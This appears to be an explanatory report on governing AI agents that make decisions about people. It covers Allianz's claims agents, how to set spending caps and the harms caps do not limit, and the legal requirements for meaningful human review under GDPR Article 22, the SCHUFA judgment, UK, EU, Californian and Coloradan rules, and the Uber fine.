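In July 2025, Allianz Australia introduced Project Nemo, a group of seven AI agents that handles claims for food spoiled in a power cut. Only claims under A$500 qualify. These claims are simple, but a storm can produce many of them in a few days, when staff are also dealing with damaged houses.

One agent plans the sequence of work and another handles data security. Others check that the policy covers the loss, compare the claim with weather records, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payment, and the last writes a summary for audit. A claims employee then makes the final decision on the payout. As Allianz described it in 2025, the system was at the approval step or just below it, depending on who issues the payment.

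The A$500 limit per claim determines which claims the agents may handle, but they still can't pay one without the employee's decision. The limit doesn't cap the total, so if a storm led to 4,000 claims, the insurer could pay out up to A$2 million through this process in a week. The employees' decisions are the main protection against a mistake that affects many claims, such as weather data that puts the storm in the wrong suburb.

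That protection depends on how many errors the employees catch. If the agents got 5% of the 4,000 claims wrong and the employees caught one error in three, as the doctors did in Biro's simulation, about 133 errors would get through. If these were all overpayments, they would cost at most about A$67,000. An insurer could easily afford that, so a low cap makes weak review much less expensive.

Allianz reported that the system cut the time to process and settle these claims by 80%. Customers benefit from faster settlement, but Allianz did not say in its announcement how often the agents were right, how often employees overruled them, or whether employees found errors planted to test them. That information would help decide whether to let the agents pay claims alone or raise the limit to A$1,000.

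### Raising a cap

Companies often promote an agent by raising its cap. An agent that could refund up to $50 without approval may now refund up to $100, while everything else stays the same. This is a smaller step than removing approval altogether, and the company can easily reverse it.

EU trading rules offer some guidance on setting caps. A firm's market and credit risk limits must take account of its capital and experience, including how long it has traded with algorithms. ESMA expects firms to base their order limits on quantitative data, write down the reasons, and record how often each limit blocks an order. Traders can't raise a hard limit without involving risk and compliance staff. For a refund agent, this would mean that a support manager who wants shorter queues shouldn't raise the cap alone.

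The number of blocked actions shows how inconvenient a cap is, but it doesn't measure the agent's error rate. An agent that reaches its daily cap every afternoon may be issuing correct refunds or incorrect ones. AWS's policy engine can run a new rule in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked, so a company can see how a different cap would affect its work before enforcing it. These logs don't measure the error rate either.

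A record of small refunds is also poor evidence about larger ones. If the agent has only acted alone on refunds up to $50, its record contains none between $50 and $100, where the products are different and fraud pays better. The shop would need evidence from that range, which could come from a shadow run, or from refunds the agent prepared at the approval step, provided someone had measured how often reviewers catch errors.

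Even good evidence about errors doesn't settle how high the cap should be. After 3,000 independent refunds with no errors, the agent's true error rate is probably below 0.1%. The table shows what doubling both caps would do:

| | $50 per refund, 100 a day | $100 per refund, 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily loss at a 0.1% error rate | At most $5 | At most $20 |
| Maximum daily loss | $5,000 | $20,000 |

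The average loss stays trivial, but the maximum loss rises by $15,000. The 3,000 refunds are good evidence about the average loss but almost no evidence about the maximum, which depends on rare faults such as a bad update. Knight's router typically handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and its long record of correct orders gave no protection when an update missed one server.

A company should therefore set its maximum loss according to what it can afford and how quickly it would notice a fault. With a $5,000 daily cap and a weekly audit, the shop could lose $35,000 between audits. If it audited every day, it could raise the daily cap to $35,000 without increasing that potential loss. Faster detection is probably a better reason to raise the daily cap than a longer record of clean refunds. That record is better evidence for raising the cap on a single refund.

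No company seems to have published the error record behind a decision to raise an AI agent's cap. Trading firms must review their algorithms and controls every year and write a validation report, but the regulation doesn't require them to publish it. Vendors' documentation covers how to write a cap and gives round numbers as examples, but offers no method for choosing them. A company that wants to know whether a $50 or $500 cap is normal for an agent like its own has very little to compare it with.

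### Losses that a cap doesn't limit

A value cap limits the money an agent pays out, but not the harm from a refusal. An agent that wrongly rejected every refund request would never reach any of the shop's four caps, and on a spending report it might look like an improvement. The shop would need a separate alarm for an unusual fall in refunds, and an easy way for customers to reach a person.

The harm from a data leak has no natural cap either. The refund agent looks up orders without approval, and one message that sends a customer's address to a violent former partner could do more harm than all 600 mistaken refunds. A volume cap on lookups would limit how many records an attacker could copy, but it wouldn't prevent the first leak. Restricting what the agent can see is more effective. Utah's limits on the drugs that Doctronic's AI may renew are closer to this kind of control, since they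 rule out some of the most dangerous actions rather than only limiting their number.

A policy engine can check some kinds of content. In the bank example, it blocks a dispute form that seems to contain a Social Security number. It can only allow or block a request, so it can't remove the number and let the rest through. AWS gives the example of a rule that agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest, which the engine can't enforce because the rule doesn't refer to any particular action. For the same reason, the engine can't check most of what affects a company's reputation. Caps on value and volume wouldn't stop an insulting reply to a grieving customer either, because it involves no money and a single message is enough for a news story.

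Caps also don't make an action lawful. Many of Knight's orders sold shares that it had neither borrowed nor arranged to borrow, and it didn't mark them as short sales, which broke two further rules. A working cap would have stopped the router sooner, but the first of those orders would still have been unlawful. Prices also moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks in which Knight made over half of the trades, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have. A cap based on what Knight could afford to lose would not have accounted for their losses.

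An unlawful pattern can also go unnoticed when the amounts are small. If an agent approved $40 refunds for customers in one district and refused them in another, no single decision would look important and the total would stay well under the cap. The company would find the pattern only by comparing decisions across groups of customers. Each refused customer might also have a legal right to an explanation, or to a decision by a person, whatever the amount.

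## The SCHUFA judgment: legal limits on decisions made without people

Some decisions about people legally require a person, however good an agent's record is and however low its caps are. In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on how organizations may use personal data. The EU's Court of Justice applied it to credit scores in 2023, in a case usually named after the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court treated the score as a decision in itself, even though SCHUFA supplied it only as information, so the judgment affects agents at the bottom of the permission ladder as well as the top.

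### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 applies only when three conditions hold together, according to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment under its official name:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's reliability, health, work or similar qualities.
3. The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

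Refusing someone a state benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court reads it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. A company may make a solely automated decision of this kind only if one of three exceptions applies:

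- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

European regulators interpret "necessary" in the contract exception narrowly, so having a contract with the customer is not enough by itself. They also expect a company to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. A lender that gets 50,000 applications a week has a better argument for automation than one that gets 50, whose staff could probably decide them all.

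Even under an exception, people keep the right to have someone at the company intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. The company must also tell them that it makes automated decisions, describe the possible consequences and explain the logic in meaningful terms. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, need either explicit consent to that use or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A lender whose agent acts alone therefore still needs employees who can reopen a refusal, and it must understand the basis for the agent's decisions well enough to explain it.

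### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA gives banks and other clients a score that predicts how likely a person is to repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong.

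SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. A company could make the same argument for an agent at the suggestion step.

Hesse's data protection regulator rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

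On December 7, 2023, the Court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It found that all three conditions were met. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court interpreted the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which met the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The score therefore had a significant effect on the applicant, even though SCHUFA itself didn't refuse loans.

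The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score. The bank would have to explain its own decision if that was automated, but it usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. An applicant like OQ could then be unable to get an explanation of the score from either company.

The judgment didn't ban credit scores, and it left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court in Wiesbaden still had to check whether a German statute on scoring provided a valid exception. That court doubted that it did, because the statute regulated only how companies use a score, not how an agency produces one.

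According to a 2023 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, the score counted as a decision because of the finding about how banks used it. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the Court might have reached a different result. The Court gave no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score.

### When a suggestion is already a decision

An agent at the suggestion step has no authority to refuse a loan. But if employees nearly always follow its advice to refuse one, that advice has much the same effect as SCHUFA's score, and a court could treat it as the decision. The same applies at the drafting step if an employee sends the agent's refusal letters unchanged.

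A case most resembles SCHUFA when an outside company supplies the advice. Suppose a recruitment firm's agent ranks 300 applicants and the employer interviews only the top ten. For the other 290, the ranking has probably decided the outcome, although the employer would say its managers choose whom to hire.

The Court's concern about a gap applies less to an agent that a company runs itself, because the company can find out how its own agent works. A dispute over such an agent would probably be about whether employees were really involved. Regulators took a strict view of this before SCHUFA. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarizes EU and UK guidance that reviewers should check the system's recommendation and not routinely apply it. Calling an agent "advisory" in a policy document therefore doesn't take it outside Article 22.

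A company can look for this problem in its own records, but the overall acceptance rate may hide it. Suppose a lender's agent assesses 1,000 applications:

| Agent's advice | Applications | Staff follow the advice | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 97 | 97% |
| Approve | 900 | 700 | 78% |
| Total | 1,000 | 797 | 80% |

Staff refuse 97% of the applicants the agent advises against, although they accept 80% of its recommendations overall. The lender should use the 97% figure to judge whether staff think for themselves, because the SCHUFA judgment also depended on how banks treated applicants with low scores.

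That figure doesn't prove that staff follow the agent blindly, because the agent may be right. To measure the agent's influence, the lender could have staff assess some applications before they see its advice. If they would have refused 95 of the 100 anyway, the agent has little influence. If they would have refused only 60, its advice probably accounts for about 37 of the refusals. The Court has not adopted a test like this, and it didn't ask whether banks would have refused the same people without a score. A lender with good results could still lose in court, but it would have much better evidence than a job description that gives employees the final decision.

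### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The most detailed recent guidance is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. It interprets UK law but addresses the question that also arises under Article 22. The ICO expects a reviewer to be able to change the outcome, have the authority and training to do so, and consider the relevant information. The table applies these criteria to an agent that refuses loans once an employee approves the refusal.

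| The ICO's criterion | Approval step that probably passes | Approval step that probably fails |
|---|---|---|
| Review comes while the outcome can still change | The agent holds the refusal until the employee decides | The refusal goes out and the employee checks it that evening |
| The reviewer has discretion and authority | The employee can grant the loan | Every override needs a manager's permission, which is rarely given |
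| The reviewer understands the system | The employee knows which applicants the agent tends to misjudge | The employee knows only how to use the Approve button |
| The reviewer considers the relevant data | The employee reads the application and income records | The employee sees a score and a recommendation |

These criteria apply to every decision. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. If an agent acts alone and someone reviews a 10% sample, the other 90% of its decisions are solely automated. Checking every decision afterwards doesn't change this, because a human has to be involved before the company applies the decision to the person. Random samples and later checks are still good ways to find errors, but they don't move an agent from acting alone to the approval step.

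Setting the agent's limits doesn't count as human involvement either. The ICO explains that people design a system long before it makes a decision about a particular person. It makes an exception for simple rules. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and software applies that rule, a person has made the decision. The same may be true of a refund agent that pays every claim made within thirty days of delivery, but an agent that judges whether a customer seems honest makes its own decision.

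An approval step can also fail because of its settings. By default, HiveMQ runs a request if nobody answers within five minutes, so a decision about a person could go through with no human involvement. A heavy workload can have nearly the same effect. An employee who handles 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. That might be enough for an application with no income listed, but probably not for one with thirty pages of bank statements.

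The ICO also advises companies to keep a record of how the person was involved. A log that records only "approved" is weak evidence, since some reviewers approve almost everything. It is more convincing if it also shows what the employee opened, how long they took and what they changed. A company may therefore find it easier to demonstrate real involvement at the drafting step, where the employee's edits are part of the record. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, from its report on recruitment, describes involvement that isn't meaningful as a token gesture or "rubber stamp".

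A review can meet the legal criteria and still miss most errors, as the doctors' reviews did in Biro's simulation. The ICO's criteria describe the conditions for a proper review but don't include a minimum catch rate, so a company still has to test its reviewers with seeded errors.

### Status of the main rules in December 2026

Other laws differ mainly in whether a person must take part before the decision or only if someone challenges it.

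| Law | Must a person take part in each decision? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the effect is significant and no exception applies | In force, unchanged |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Usually no, but people can challenge the decision | In force since February 5, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, but someone must be able to oversee a high-risk system | Starts December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit |
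| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | No, but people can usually opt out or appeal | Businesses must comply by January 1, 2027 |
| California's law on medical necessity | Yes, for denials, delays and changes | In force since January 1, 2025 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | No, but people can ask for human review | Replaced the state's 2024 AI law; starts January 1, 2027 |

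### The UK's change from prohibition to challenge

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. As amended, the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts into law a standard that regulators had already applied.

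A British company may now usually let an agent make significant decisions alone without needing an exception. It must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the ICO describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. The new rules don't apply to decisions made before they took effect, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

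The old approach still applies to sensitive data. An agent can't make a significant decision alone using someone's health records, for example, unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision has both a basis in contract or law and a substantial public interest. A company also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that UK law approves in advance, to justify using the data for a solely automated decision.

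The right to challenge a decision protects only the people who use it. Suppose a lender's agent wrongly refuses 50 people and five of them contest the decision. Even if the lender corrects all five refusals, the other 45 people go without a loan. A meaningful review of every refusal could catch some of those mistakes without a complaint, but the lender would also have to pay to review the correct refusals.

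Some details of the UK rules could still change. Ministers can make regulations defining which kinds of review count as meaningful, and the ICO plans to base a statutory code on its guidance, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. But the ICO warned in October that companies remain responsible for personal data when AI acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

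### What became of the EU's digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One change would have reworded Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The lender with 50 applications a week could then have automated its refusals much more easily.

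EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. EU data protection authorities were less critical but thought the change needed clarification, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22. The member states agreed on their final negotiating position on October 21 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes several changes to the GDPR in that position, including rules on AI training, but none to Article 22. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position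 before it could negotiate with the member states, so Article 22 could still change. For now, the original text and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

The part of the omnibus that deals with the EU AI Act has become law. The Council adopted it on June 29, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It postponed the August 2026 start of the rules for high-risk systems, which include many that companies use to assess job applicants, evaluate borrowers or dismiss workers.

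Article 14 of the AI Act is one of the postponed rules. It requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

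Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require anyone to approve individual decisions. A lending agent could act alone and still comply, provided that someone competent was watching and could intervene. But its unreviewed refusals would still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if no exception applied, so a company has to check both laws.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that makes significant decisions about people in lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply if the technology replaces a person's decision or "substantially replaces" it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

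- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyze it along with other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

This is close to the ICO's list. But if the reviewer meets all three requirements, the Californian rules don't apply, even if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the software. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a person decide, but the regulator removed that part. A company that sells scores like SCHUFA's might therefore face stricter rules in the EU than in California if its clients review the scores properly.

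Where the rules apply, a business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology and, if asked, explain how it reached a decision. It must usually also let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

California has gone further for health insurance. Under Senate Bill 1120, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. An agent may gather the records and draft a recommendation, but it can't deny the care. The law doesn't restrict approvals in the same way, so an insurer could let an agent approve a scan on its own and require a doctor to decide every refusal. Utah's waiver, by contrast, let software do prescription work that the state normally reserves for licensed professionals.

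Separating approvals from refusals makes sense for other agents too, because a wrong approval usually costs the company money while a wrong refusal harms the customer. But if the agent approves all the easy cases, doctors see only the cases it would deny, and they may come to expect that a denial is correct.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, the state replaced it with a narrower law. The original would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their AI systems and to assess the systems' impact. The replacement mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavorable ones, and let people correct their data and ask for human review.

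### A refund, a loan refusal and a dismissal

The table shows the highest step an agent could reach for three decisions under the data protection and privacy rules in each place. Other laws may set a lower limit.

| Decision | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund | Acting alone | Acting alone | Acting alone |
| Loan refusal | Approval step, or acting alone under an exception | Acting alone, with safeguards | Acting alone |
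| Dismissal | Approval step in nearly all cases | Acting alone, with safeguards | Acting alone, with notice and an opt-out or appeal from 2027 |

A decision about refunding a $40 kettle will rarely affect anyone as much as losing a loan or a job, so Article 22 and its UK replacement normally don't apply. California's list of significant decisions doesn't include shop refunds. The agent can approve or refuse the refund on its own, but a customer with a right to a refund under consumer law keeps that right whatever the agent decides.

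The answer is less certain when the amount or the customer's circumstances change. Refusing $400 for a broken refrigerator could seriously affect a family with little money. The ICO advises companies that can't reliably identify such people to apply the safeguards to all their decisions. The shop could do this cheaply by letting the agent pay refunds alone and passing every refusal to a worker. If the agent also labels customers as fraudsters or closes their accounts, the shop should assess those actions separately, because their effects can be much more serious.

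In the EU, an employee must properly review each loan refusal unless the lender can rely on an exception. Explicit consent is the most obvious exception for an online loan, but consent must be a free choice, so the lender should offer applicants a human decision as an alternative. If the lender relies on the contract exception, it must show why it needs automation. Under either exception, a refused applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the case. The lender can't avoid these duties by moving the agent down to the suggestion step if staff then follow its advice as closely as the German banks followed SCHUFA's scores.

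A British lender needs an exception only if the agent uses sensitive data. In California, the new privacy rules will have little effect on most consumer loans, because the state's privacy law exempts data that a federal financial privacy law covers. The agent can therefore act alone there, but federal credit law still requires the lender to give the applicant specific reasons for a refusal.

An EU employer would struggle to use any of the exceptions to justify an automated dismissal. A manager can nearly always make the decision, so automation is hardly necessary for the employment contract. Workers also depend on their employer, which makes it doubtful that their consent would be free. The agent could collect the evidence, draft the letter and even send it after a manager's approval, but the manager has to examine the case and be able to keep the worker on. In one of the ICO's examples of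 meaningful involvement, software counts how often an employee was late and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding on a warning. A dismissal would need at least as much human involvement.

The largest penalty in this area went to the ride-hailing company Uber. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Dutch authority found no human intervention and considered the effect significant because blocked drivers couldn't earn money through Uber. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

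The authority found that software had permanently blocked some drivers with persistently low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent decisions and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment.

The temporary suspensions are the more useful part of the case for other companies. ExxonMobil treats reversible actions as safer to delegate, and many companies would let an agent suspend an account at once and have a person review it later. But restoring an Uber driver's account does not recover the fares missed during the suspension. If the Dutch decision survives the appeal, a company that lets an agent suspend workers without human approval may already have made a significant automated decision by the time anyone reviews the suspension.

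An EU directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a platform worker, such as an Uber driver. Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for consent or contracts.

A British employer has more freedom under data protection law, but letting an agent dismiss someone on its own would still be risky. Employees who qualify for protection against unfair dismissal can generally expect a fair procedure and a chance to answer the case against them before the employer decides. An employer that offered human review only after the dismissal might satisfy the data protection rules and still lose at an employment tribunal.
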